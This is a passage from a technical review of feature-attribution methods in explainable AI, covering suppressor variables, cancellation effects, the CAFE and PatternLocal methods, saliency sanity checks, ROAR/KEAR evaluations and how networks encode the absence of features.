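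*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version for a classifier with two features whose noise is correlated. With marginal filling-in, the suppressor's Shapley value is a fixed multiple of the suppressor's own value, so the sign of the score again follows the noise. The score can also be large. In one of the paper's settings, the best classifier has a weight of 0.70 on the informative feature and −0.71 on the suppressor, so ignoring features with small weights would not remove the suppressor.

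A suppressor's weight can also be positive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where x₁ = y − x₂. The best model adds the two features, so the suppressor, x₂, has a weight of +1.

Most popular methods give suppressors a score. The list that Haufe and colleagues compile includes:

- gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation
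- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input
- SHAP, with either marginal or conditional filling-in
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions become
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would change the decision.

Conditional filling-in does not help, even though it takes correlations into account. If y and d are both standard normal, the conditional score of x₂ is (y − d)/4. Learning x₂ first does not change the expected output, but learning it after x₁ does, and the Shapley value averages the two effects.

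A few methods do give the suppressor a score of exactly zero in the analysis by Wilming and colleagues. The simplest is the Pattern method, which scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output is y, and the suppressor x₂ is independent of y, so their covariance is zero.

The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* tested this on synthetic images of 8 × 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the class appeared only in the left half, and a distracting pattern appeared in the upper corners on both sides. Any score in the right half was therefore an error. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance reached only about 0.6 at separating the relevant pixels from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Pattern method came close to 1.

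This result depends on what counts as a correct explanation. The benchmark also marked the classifiers' own weights as faulty because they were not zero in the right half, so a method that described these classifiers perfectly would have lost points.

### Should a suppressor get a score?

Haufe and colleagues think that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with what the model is trained to predict. Their main argument is that people already read scores this way when they use them to check models, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world. In an example from the original LIME paper, a doctor learns that a model treated "no fatigue" as evidence against flu and uses this to decide whether to trust the model. Wilming and colleagues object that the doctor can't tell from LIME whether such a feature is a suppressor, and so might reject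 a good model because it relies on something unrelated to the disease.

The opposing view is that attribution should describe the model, and the model does use x₂. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal filling-in supports this view, and so does a practical concern. If the instrument that measures x₂ breaks and always reads 0, the model will output y + d instead of y, so someone maintaining the system needs to know that it depends on x₂. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a model's sensitivity to its inputs can help with debugging, but they argue that nobody can interpret that sensitivity properly without knowing how the features vary together in the training data.

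No method can meet both Sundararajan and colleagues' condition and Haufe and colleagues' condition. Sundararajan and colleagues require a feature to get a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ. With a baseline of (1, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the output of x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 to 0, so x₂ must get a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues require x₂ to get a score of zero because it is independent of y.

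The second view seems right about what the model did. Once we know x₁, x₂ is evidence about y. If x₁ is 1.5, a higher value of x₂ means that more of the 1.5 is noise and that y is lower. The slope of −1 for x₂ describes this correctly, but it doesn't show that high values of x₂ go with low values of y in general.

We can recognise a suppressor by changing the features together, as they vary in the data. Suppose y stays at 1 while d rises from 0.5 to 2. Then x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1.5, and the output remains 1. If we raise x₂ alone from 0.5 to 2, the output falls from 1 to −0.5. An experiment that edits only x₂ therefore finds real inhibition in the model but does not show how the output responds when the noise itself changes.

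The distinction matters for audits of discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use a protected attribute, such as sex, either to predict job performance or to subtract the attribute's influence on another measurement. The second use makes the output less dependent on the attribute. An auditor can't tell the two uses apart from the size and sign of the score alone.

### Attempts to remove suppressors

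The original Pattern method works for linear models. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to nonlinear ones with a method called PatternLocal. They first approximate the model near one input with a linear function w·x, using the weights w that LIME, SHAP or the gradient provides. Then they look at training examples near that input and compute, for each feature j,

score of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / Var(w·x)

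For the model x₁ − x₂, the formula gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In practice, the formula includes an extra term that keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples.

Their nonlinear example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. An ideal classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The slope of this function with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so whether x₃ looks like positive or negative evidence depends on which signal is larger. PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero, according to their derivation.

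However, the derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, while the method is supposed to use nearby examples. In a very small neighbourhood, smoothly distributed features vary almost independently, so the formula returns the original weights multiplied by a common factor, which restores the suppressor's score. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show the noise correlation, which makes the explanation less local.

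Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64 × 64 images containing shapes like Tetris pieces in noise. It generally did much better than other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they do not examine the model. In a second test, on brain scans with artificial lesions, the filters failed on examples where the lesions lacked clear edges. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, and it works best when the images line up with one another, as medical scans often do.

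None of these tests shows whether the signs are right, because both this benchmark and the one in *Scrutinizing XAI* compare the absolute sizes of the scores with the correct regions. Unlike a negative contribution, a negative pattern score only indicates that the feature tends to be low where the model's output is high. Like a conditional Shapley value, a pattern score can be negative for a feature the model ignores if that feature tends to fall when one the model uses rises. PatternLocal can therefore remove one kind of misleading negative score and introduce another.

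Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only features that are associated with the target and that a conventional method also selects. This would remove both suppressors and features the model ignores, but it would also hide the model's dependence on the instrument that measures x₂.

### When opposing effects cancel

Cancellation creates the opposite problem, where a feature lowers the output but has no negative score. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation* gives the example f = (x₁ − x₂)², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The slope for x₁ is 2(x₁ − x₂), and the slope for x₂ is the negative of that. The two features are equal everywhere on the straight line from baseline to input, so both slopes are zero there and integrated gradients scores both features zero. But removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has a removal effect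 of −1.

The paper suggests averaging over several paths that leave the straight line, but averaging signed scores this way does not help for this function. If x₁ moves first, it gets +1 and x₂ gets −1. If x₂ moves first, the signs are reversed, so the average is zero. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike must give both features zero, because their scores have to be equal and add up to zero. Only the scores on the separate paths, or the average of their absolute values, would show that the features matter.

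Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, describe a similar case in a single neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

risk = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ indicates chest pain, and x₂ indicates that the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both, the neuron outputs 0, the same as for a patient with neither. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero, although the output would be 0.9 if x₂ were absent.

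They define such conflicts by removal. A set of features C counteracts another set C′ if

[f(x) − f(x without C)] / [f(x without C) − f(x without C and C′)] < 0

The denominator is the effect of C′ when C is absent, and the numerator is the change in output when C returns. A negative ratio means that C at least partly reverses the effect of C′. For the heart-attack neuron, x₂ counteracts x₁ because the ratio is (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0) = −1. But x₁ does not counteract x₂, because removing x₁ (the chest pain) leaves the output at 0.

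To estimate how common this is, Dejl and colleagues counted inactive neurons that receive nonzero input. On tabular data, these made up an average of 49% of the neurons in simple networks and 30% in a type of transformer. The true share of conflicts may be lower, because the count also includes any neurons whose inputs all push them down.

### Keeping positive and negative parts separate

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares each neuron's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back to the inputs. One of its rules, RevealCancel, groups the inputs to a neuron into a positive total P and a negative total −N. It then averages the effect of each total over the two orders in which they could arrive. If r is the neuron's input at the baseline and g is its activation function, the positive part is

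½[g(r + P) − g(r)] + ½[g(r + P − N) − g(r − N)]

The negative part has the same form with P and −N swapped. For the heart-attack neuron, r = 0, P = 0.9 and N = 1, so chest pain gets +0.45 and the breathing symptom gets −0.45. These are also the Shapley values. The signs are right, but each score is, in magnitude, half the effect that the breathing symptom cancelled.

RevealCancel can still return zero when two neurons cancel each other. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network that outputs 1 if its two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. (On binary inputs, this is one minus the squared difference from the earlier example.) One hidden neuron responds when x₁ is larger, and the other responds when x₂ is larger. At (1, 1), x₁ has a positive part in one neuron and an equal negative part in the other. RevealCancel adds them, so x₁ gets zero, and so does x₂.

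CAFE, the method that the paper introduces, keeps the two parts separate all the way through the network and reports a positive and a negative score for every feature. It works as follows:

1. At the input, it records how far each feature lies above or below its baseline value.
2. At a linear layer, it adds up the upward and downward effects in separate totals. For example, a decrease multiplied by a negative weight goes into the upward total. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds, have their own scores.
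3. At an activation function, it estimates both the effects that actually reached the output and the effects that the opposing inputs cancelled. A setting c between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the cancelled effects get.

For the network that compares two binary inputs, CAFE with c = 1 gives each feature both +1 and −1. In the heart-attack neuron, chest pain gets +0.9 and the breathing symptom gets −0.9. With c = 0, both scores for this neuron are zero, because neither feature's effect reached the output.

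A more extreme example in the same paper uses a neuron with GELU activation. GELU resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is lowest at an input near −0.75. The scores correspond to the function GELU(50x₁ − 51x₂), with a baseline of (1, 1) and an input of (2, 2). The last row below gives its removal effects.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −5.66 | +5.77 |
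| RevealCancel | +24.56 | −24.44 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | +0.00 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −0.00 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | +49.16 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −49.16 |
| Effect of removal | −0.05 | −49.05 |

Integrated gradients makes x₂ look like the positive evidence, although returning x₂ to its baseline value would raise the output by 49. This happens because the neuron's total input goes from −1 to −2, a region where GELU rises slightly as its input falls, so the output changes by only about 0.11. The average slope there is small and negative, but multiplying it by the weights of 50 and −51 produces large scores with misleading signs.

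RevealCancel and CAFE with c = 1 both identify x₂ as the feature that holds the output down. But the score of +49.16 for x₁ is what x₁ could have added if x₂ had stayed at its baseline value. The actual output for this input was far below 49, so a reader who treats the score as an actual contribution will greatly overestimate what x₁ added.

Nothing in the model determines the right value of c. On synthetic data with built-in cancellation, Dejl and colleagues found that c = 1 usually did best. In the smallest ReLU networks, the average error with c = 1 was 0.35, compared with 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 3.18 for integrated gradients. This comparison depends on the correct scores they derived from their own data-generating process. For two larger GELU networks, c = 0.75 did better, and they suggest that c = 1 may exaggerate some conflicts. They left RevealCancel out of the experiments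 because the only available software for it was too old to work with theirs.

On real data, c = 0.5 was the better choice. Dejl and colleagues measured the error when the scores were used to predict the model's response to large changes in the input. On a dataset of home-loan applicants, the error was 30.2 for CAFE, 31.8 for sampled Shapley values and 36.3 for integrated gradients. On a German credit dataset, CAFE and integrated gradients had the same error at the precision reported. These comparisons used a single score for each feature, CAFE's positive part minus its negative part, so they did not test whether reporting the two parts separately is useful. In the network that compares two binary inputs, this single score would be zero for both features.

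CAFE's theoretical guarantee is also narrow. It covers only conflicts inside individual neurons, in ReLU networks of the simplest layered type with a zero baseline and c = 1. It doesn't guarantee that the scores for the whole network reveal every conflict between inputs, and it doesn't cover GELU networks or transformers.

The removal definition gives a more direct test of whether one particular feature is cancelling another. The test takes three runs of the model: one with both features, one without the suspected canceller and one without either. Testing every combination this way is rarely practical, since 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs and a conflict may involve larger groups. CAFE takes about as long as other gradient-based methods, so researchers could use it to choose which pairs to test.

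## Do attribution methods pass sanity checks when the sign is kept or dropped?

It depends on the method. Integrated gradients passes the best-known check when its scores keep their signs, but appears to fail when only their sizes are compared. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing its scores, fails either way. Critics have since found serious flaws in the check, and no version of it can show that a method's signs are correct.

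### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, begin with a simple requirement. An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned, so the heatmap, or saliency map, should change a lot if random numbers replace the learned weights. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute a map for one image and one class, using the trained network.
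2. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one nearest the output, with small random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure how similar the two maps are.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.

They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact. The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing.

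The methods included the plain slope, the slope multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation also computes a slope by working backwards from the output, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. GradCAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average slopes, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero. Guided GradCAM multiplies the results of guided backpropagation and GradCAM.

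Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also measured image similarity with SSIM, which compares small patches, and with another measure that compares the directions of edges.

The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For one X-ray of a child's bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate age and one with random weights.

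The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the sign was kept. A bird remained visible in their maps after several rounds of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A second test, on networks trained with shuffled labels, gave a similar result. The signs of the integrated-gradients scores changed, but the digit was still clearly visible in the attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

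### Why the picture survives

Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by the pixel's distance from its baseline. Randomising the weights changes the slope but leaves the pixel alone. Here are four pixels with a black baseline, where every slope is either +1 or −1:

| Brightness | Slope, trained | Score, trained | Slope, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | +1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
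| 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |

The absolute scores equal the brightnesses, so their rank correlation is 1 whatever the signs of the random slopes. The rank correlation of the signed scores is −0.2 here and averages zero over all 16 possible sets of random signs. In a real network the slopes also vary in size, which weakens the correlation between absolute scores without removing it.

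Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had raised this point in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly are two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, so they were defending their own method. On 50 MNIST digits, they found that the signed correlation dropped to zero as the network became random, while the absolute correlation stayed close to 1.

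They found a second cause in the black background of MNIST images. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black, so with a black baseline they score zero in any network. When the signs are dropped, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and the correlation mostly measures whether the maps agree on which pixels belong to the digit. If two maps have zeros in the same 80% of places and random positive numbers elsewhere, their expected rank correlation is about 0.98.

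Leaving out the black pixels reduced the absolute correlation to about 0.4. The remaining correlation seems to come from brightness, because multiplying the same digit by two different sets of random numbers gave an average of 0.42.

Integrated-gradients scores add up to the difference in logits between image and baseline, and this total approached zero as the network became random. The usual display also hides this change, because software normally rescales each map to fill the colour range, which makes a map with tiny scores look as strong as any other. When Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a figure 8 visibly flipped from one sign to the other.

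*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) examined versions of integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the resulting maps contained almost no trace of the image.

For integrated gradients on these digits, the signs of the attributions depended on training, while their sizes largely reflected the image. A map that shows only sizes therefore omits the signs, which are more informative.

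Keeping the signs does not help if the similarity measure barely responds to them. When Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM on signed maps, the integrated-gradients maps still scored as similar. One likely reason is that SSIM's formula includes small constants, so two patches with attribution scores near zero count as nearly identical whatever their signs. By SSIM, GradCAM's maps also stayed about as similar as guided backpropagation's, although Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM as passing.

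### Flaws in the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a different kind of test ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the slope, slope times input and integrated gradients. Several of them had helped develop LRP, so they too had a stake in the result.

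They give two main reasons for the disagreement. The first is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. SSIM is close to its minimum when two maps are unrelated, so a method that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would score almost perfectly. The slopes of deep ReLU networks resemble random noise, which gives slope-based methods an unfair advantage.

The second reason is that randomising from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter. Features that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. For example, suppose two equally large groups of neurons have random weights, and one group's activations are at least ten times as strong as the other's. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder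 and colleagues implies that the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. A good map should therefore keep some of its structure when the top layers become random.

This argument applies more to the sizes of scores than to their signs. After randomisation, a strongly activated region will probably keep a large score, but the score may change sign because a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Binder and colleagues therefore say the test is especially misleading with absolute scores. They recommend using it only to check whether randomisation changes the map at all, not to rank methods that pass.

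The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A good map should highlight that object and differ from the map of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the reward for noise. Their "efficient" version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly over the bins. The result is

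(entropy after full randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful method should give a positive number, because a random network's map should be more disorderly.

The slope-based methods looked worse in the smooth version, and guided backpropagation moved above them in the efficient one. Hedström and colleagues scored the tests for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and at least one of the new versions scored higher in each of the 16 comparisons, often by a small margin. But even the efficient version sometimes ranked GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages slopes over noisy copies of the image) or a version of LRP below a map of random numbers. The maps from every real method changed to some degree when the network became random, so they all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

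Passing these checks doesn't show whether the signs are right. Suppose a bug makes a program report every integrated-gradients score with the opposite sign. The bug flips the signs in the maps from both before and after randomisation, so it doesn't change the rank correlation or SSIM between them. The entropies also stay the same, because flipping the signs only reverses the order of the bins. The faulty program therefore gets the same result as the correct one, even though it presents all the evidence for an answer as evidence against it.

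### Rules that keep only positive contributions

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that when attribution methods discard negative values, the positive scores can also become uninformative about the network's answer.

LRP starts with the logit of one class and passes it back towards the input. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among the neurons that feed it. In a common version, only positive contributions count. If h is the activation of a lower neuron and w is the weight connecting it to an upper one, the lower neuron's share is

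max(0, w × h) / sum of max(0, w × h) over all the neurons that feed the upper one

For each layer, these shares form a matrix with no negative entries. The map is the product of these matrices, applied to the vector that selects the class.

Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

| | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To lower neuron 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
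| To lower neuron 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

To explain class A, we start with all the relevance at upper neuron 1, and for class B we start with all of it at upper neuron 2. The two pixels at the bottom then receive these shares:

| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72 and 0.28 | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.650 and 0.350 |
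| 8 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.666 and 0.334 |

With one layer, the two classes have clearly different maps, but with eight the maps are almost the same. With four layers, the first pixel's share lies between 0.650 and 0.675 however the relevance is divided at the top, so randomising the last layer can hardly affect the map.

The reason is that each column of the product is a mixture of the previous product's columns, with no negative weights. Mixing brings the columns closer in direction until they all point the same way. The matrix then has rank one, and multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of that shared direction. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices tends to rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In their simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast.

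Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If each layer's matrix has columns (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), each column still adds up to 1, but two such layers multiply to the identity matrix. After any even number of layers, class A's map is therefore (1, 0) and class B's is (0, 1). Other matrices with negative entries may still converge, so keeping the negative values can preserve the information but does not always do so.

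Real networks behave much like the example. For the image classifier VGG-16, positive-only LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer, the whole map sometimes changed sign while the pattern remained, so a negative score in such a map is not evidence about the individual pixel.

They found that the maps of many related methods also hardly depended on the later layers. These included LRP in its most common setting, which gives negative contributions half the weight of positive ones. Giving negative contributions enough weight prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. Guided backpropagation fails in a related way, but the theorem does not cover it because the method treats negative values nonlinearly.

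DeepLIFT was the exception. Its positive and negative totals can affect each other in every layer, since a negative change multiplied by a negative weight is positive. When Sixt and colleagues altered DeepLIFT to keep the two totals separate, it converged like the others.

Guided backpropagation and LRP still did well when Binder and colleagues blurred patches because most ImageNet photographs have one main object. A map that highlights that object whatever class we ask about will usually mark patches that matter to the model's answer, but it could be useless for explaining why the answer was "cat" and not "dog".

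### Removing pixels and retraining

The common test of removing the highest-ranked pixels can mislead because a trained model's accuracy may fall just because the altered images differ from those it was trained on. To avoid this, Hooker and colleagues introduced remove and retrain (ROAR) in 2019. They removed the top pixels from every image in the dataset, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy was supposed to indicate a better explanation. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

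*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* attributes much of this result to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest signed scores first, so those with negative scores remain the longest and can reveal the label.

In the handwritten 7, the negative pixels form a 1. Suppose 100 images contain this vertical stroke, 40 of them 7s and 60 of them 1s. ROAR removes the stroke from the 1s, where it scores above zero, but leaves it in the 7s, where it scores below zero. Before the removal, an image with the stroke had a 40% chance of being a 7. Afterwards, every image that still has the stroke is a 7, and the new network can learn this.

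The paper's theorem that such shared features always become more informative isn't true in general. One counterexample has three equally common classes and a stroke that appears in every 1, in 6% of 7s and never in the third class. Removing the stroke from the 1s reduces its information about whether an image is a 7 from 0.16 bits to 0.03. The leak is serious only if the stroke is reasonably common in the class where it scores below zero.

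The experiments support the diagnosis better than the theorem does. At 90% removal, ROAR keeps the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels. An alternative called keep and retrain (KEAR) keeps the highest-scoring tenth, so higher accuracy is better. The new networks had these accuracies, in per cent, with integrated gradients choosing the pixels:

| Pixels kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
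| Random tenth | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Lowest-scoring tenth (ROAR) | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 |
| Highest-scoring tenth (KEAR) | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |

The tenth of a digit's pixels with the lowest integrated gradients scores was enough to identify the digit 97% of the time. This shows that pixels with negative scores contain a great deal of information about the label, although by ROAR's standard the same result makes integrated gradients much worse than chance.

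The obvious fix is to remove pixels by absolute score, which removes strong positive and negative evidence together. In the paper's illustrative example, this brought accuracy 6% below that of random removal. The fuller results come from a version that takes less compute because it retrains only the final layer. With 90% of pixels removed, accuracy on MNIST was 11.4% for integrated gradients and 32.9% for random removal, and on STL-10 it was 13.2% and 15.3%. On CIFAR-10, though, integrated gradients did slightly worse than random removal, leaving accuracy at 19.7% compared with 19.1%, so the sign problem may not be the whole explanation.

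The paper argues for tests that keep the highest-scoring pixels over tests that remove them. Removal tests are hard to interpret because an image often contains more clues than the model uses, and a network trained on the remaining pixels can learn the others. Keeping the highest-scoring pixels avoids this problem, but if a method scores pixels for the class that the model chose, the pattern of kept pixels can itself reveal that class. This leak makes the method look better under KEAR, which keeps those pixels, and worse under ROAR, which removes them.

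Comparing the last two rows of the table comes closest to testing the signs. If the signs are right, the highest-scoring tenth of pixels should be more useful for identifying the class than the lowest-scoring tenth. This was true for integrated gradients on all three datasets. For the plain slope and SmoothGrad, the lowest-scoring tenth was slightly more useful on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. This is not very surprising, since a negative slope only means that brightening the pixel would lower the output.

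Even integrated gradients did not do well on every network. The paper also tested it on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and SwinT, which is a transformer. These are the accuracies after changing half of the pixels and retraining the final layer:

| Pixels removed | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 38.1% | 45.4% |
| Lowest-scoring half | 50.1% | 52.0% |
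| Half with the largest absolute scores | 20.9% | 48.0% |

On ResNet-50, removing the pixels with the largest integrated gradients scores, for or against, did far more damage than removing random pixels. It did less damage than random removal on SwinT, so the pixels marked as most important there were no more important than pixels chosen by chance.

The paper suggests two causes. The output may be flat along most of the path from the baseline, so the average slope is not much better than the slope at the input image. Or features may cancel along the straight path, as in (x₁ − x₂)². Adding noise to the points along the path raised SwinT's accuracy from 52.0% to 68.5% when the lowest-scoring half was removed, which fits the second explanation. Whatever the cause, a method that does well on one network may not do well on another.

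### Testing scores on known logical rules

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a photograph, so Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, train networks on data whose labels follow logical rules such as AND and OR. They include inputs that are irrelevant to the label and require that these never rank above an input needed to determine it. None of the methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every situation. Many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied widely.

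Schwenke and Atzmueller also compare three ways of reading the same numbers as relevance. A hand calculation shows why the choice matters. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0, that c is irrelevant, and that each input is 0 or 1 equally often. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, the Shapley values with marginal filling-in are:

| Rule | Answer | a | b | c | Input that settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
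| a OR b | True | +0.375 | −0.125 | 0 | a |
| a AND b | False | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | b |

Ranking by signed score puts b last in the AND rule, below the irrelevant c, even though b = 0 is enough to make the answer false. Ranking by absolute value correctly puts b first, but it also places an unnecessary input above c in both rows.

For these two rules, a better solution is to keep the signs and explain the answer the model gave. The AND rule returned "false", so its scores change sign, to −0.125 for a and +0.375 for b. In both rows, the decisive input now ranks first and the unnecessary one ranks below c.

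This does not work for every rule. Suppose the answer is true when a equals (b AND c AND d), and all four inputs are 1. The model returns "true", and changing any one input would make the answer false. Yet the Shapley value of a is about −0.03, because a = 1 makes "true" less likely when the other inputs are unknown, and the Shapley value gives those cases a lot of weight. If we keep the signs, a ranks below an irrelevant input and looks like evidence against an answer that depends on it. Setting a to 0 and rerunning the model would correct the mistake.

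## Can an attribution show that something's absence mattered?

An attribution can show that something's absence mattered, but usually not if it is computed on the input we want to explain, because it then scores only what that input contains. We can see the effect of the absence when we explain the same output on other inputs that contain the missing thing and find that its presence lowers the output there.

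### Where the score would have to go

For tabular data, changing the baseline is often enough to show that an absence mattered, because a table has a column even for things that are absent. Absent features score zero against a baseline of zeros, so *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) mentions using the case in the dataset that differs most from the current one as the baseline instead. In the model f = 2a − 3b + 1 with a = 1 and b = 0, a baseline of b = 1 gives b a score of −3 × (0 − 1) = +3, which correctly counts the absence of b in favour of the answer.

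A photograph has no separate input for a spaniel's snout that could receive a score when the snout is absent. We could use a baseline photograph with a snout in one corner, but the attribution map would then highlight whatever occupies that corner of the actual photograph, such as grass.

### A neuron for "x and not z"

Hesse and colleagues show that a neuron that responds to x unless z is present needs a negative weight from a neuron in the previous layer that detects z, and a source of positive input that keeps the neuron active when z is absent. The setter neuron from earlier, max(0, p − 2q), has both, with setter-like fur (p) as the positive source and the spaniel's snout (q) as the feature that must be absent. The positive source could also be a constant, as in max(0, 1 − 2q), which is active for any input without a snout.

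An attribution may miss the suppression even when a photograph shows both the fur and the snout. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero, as it did for the heart-attack neuron, because ReLU keeps the output at zero. To see the suppression, we have to explain the value before ReLU, where p scores +1 and q scores −2. A classifier's logits usually have no ReLU after them, so they don't have this problem, but the neurons that feed them may.

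The definition of encoded absence requires only that the concept's presence lowers the neuron's activation while the rest of the input stays the same. The concept can be any family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, whether or not people have a word for it. The definition therefore covers every neuron whose activation some pattern can lower. It is harder to determine whether models use these absences to reach their answers.

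Hesse and colleagues propose two ways of finding them:

- Non-target attribution explains the logit of one class on images of other classes. To find out which absences support "Irish setter", we would explain the setter logit on photographs of spaniels and look for strongly negative regions.
- Visualisation by minimisation looks for the patterns that push a neuron's value before ReLU as low as possible. Researchers usually look for the patterns that push it as high as possible.

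Neither algorithm is entirely new. What Hesse and colleagues add is the interpretation of the results as absences that the neuron encodes.

### Two small networks

Rightward motion excites some fruit fly neurons, and leftward motion inhibits them. Hesse and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand that works similarly. Its first layer detects motion in each direction, and one of its outputs subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion. For a clip with only rightward motion, integrated gradients highlighted that motion but did not show that leftward motion would have reduced the output. For a clip with both, the leftward motion received a negative attribution. The patch that activated the output least also showed leftward motion.

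In the next experiment, a network learned to detect the absence by itself. Each image contained 8 to 12 coloured pixels in mixtures of red and blue, and half of the images also contained one green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a red and blue detector and a negative weight from a green detector, just as in the hand-built neuron. When Hesse and colleagues explained this output on an image without a green pixel, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which don't help distinguish the classes. On an image with a green pixel, the green pixel got a negative score. They confirmed the effect by adding a green pixel to images without one, which lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average.

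### Pasting patches into photographs

To look for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues examined channels, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern at every position in an image. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner. These were the average activations afterwards:

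| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
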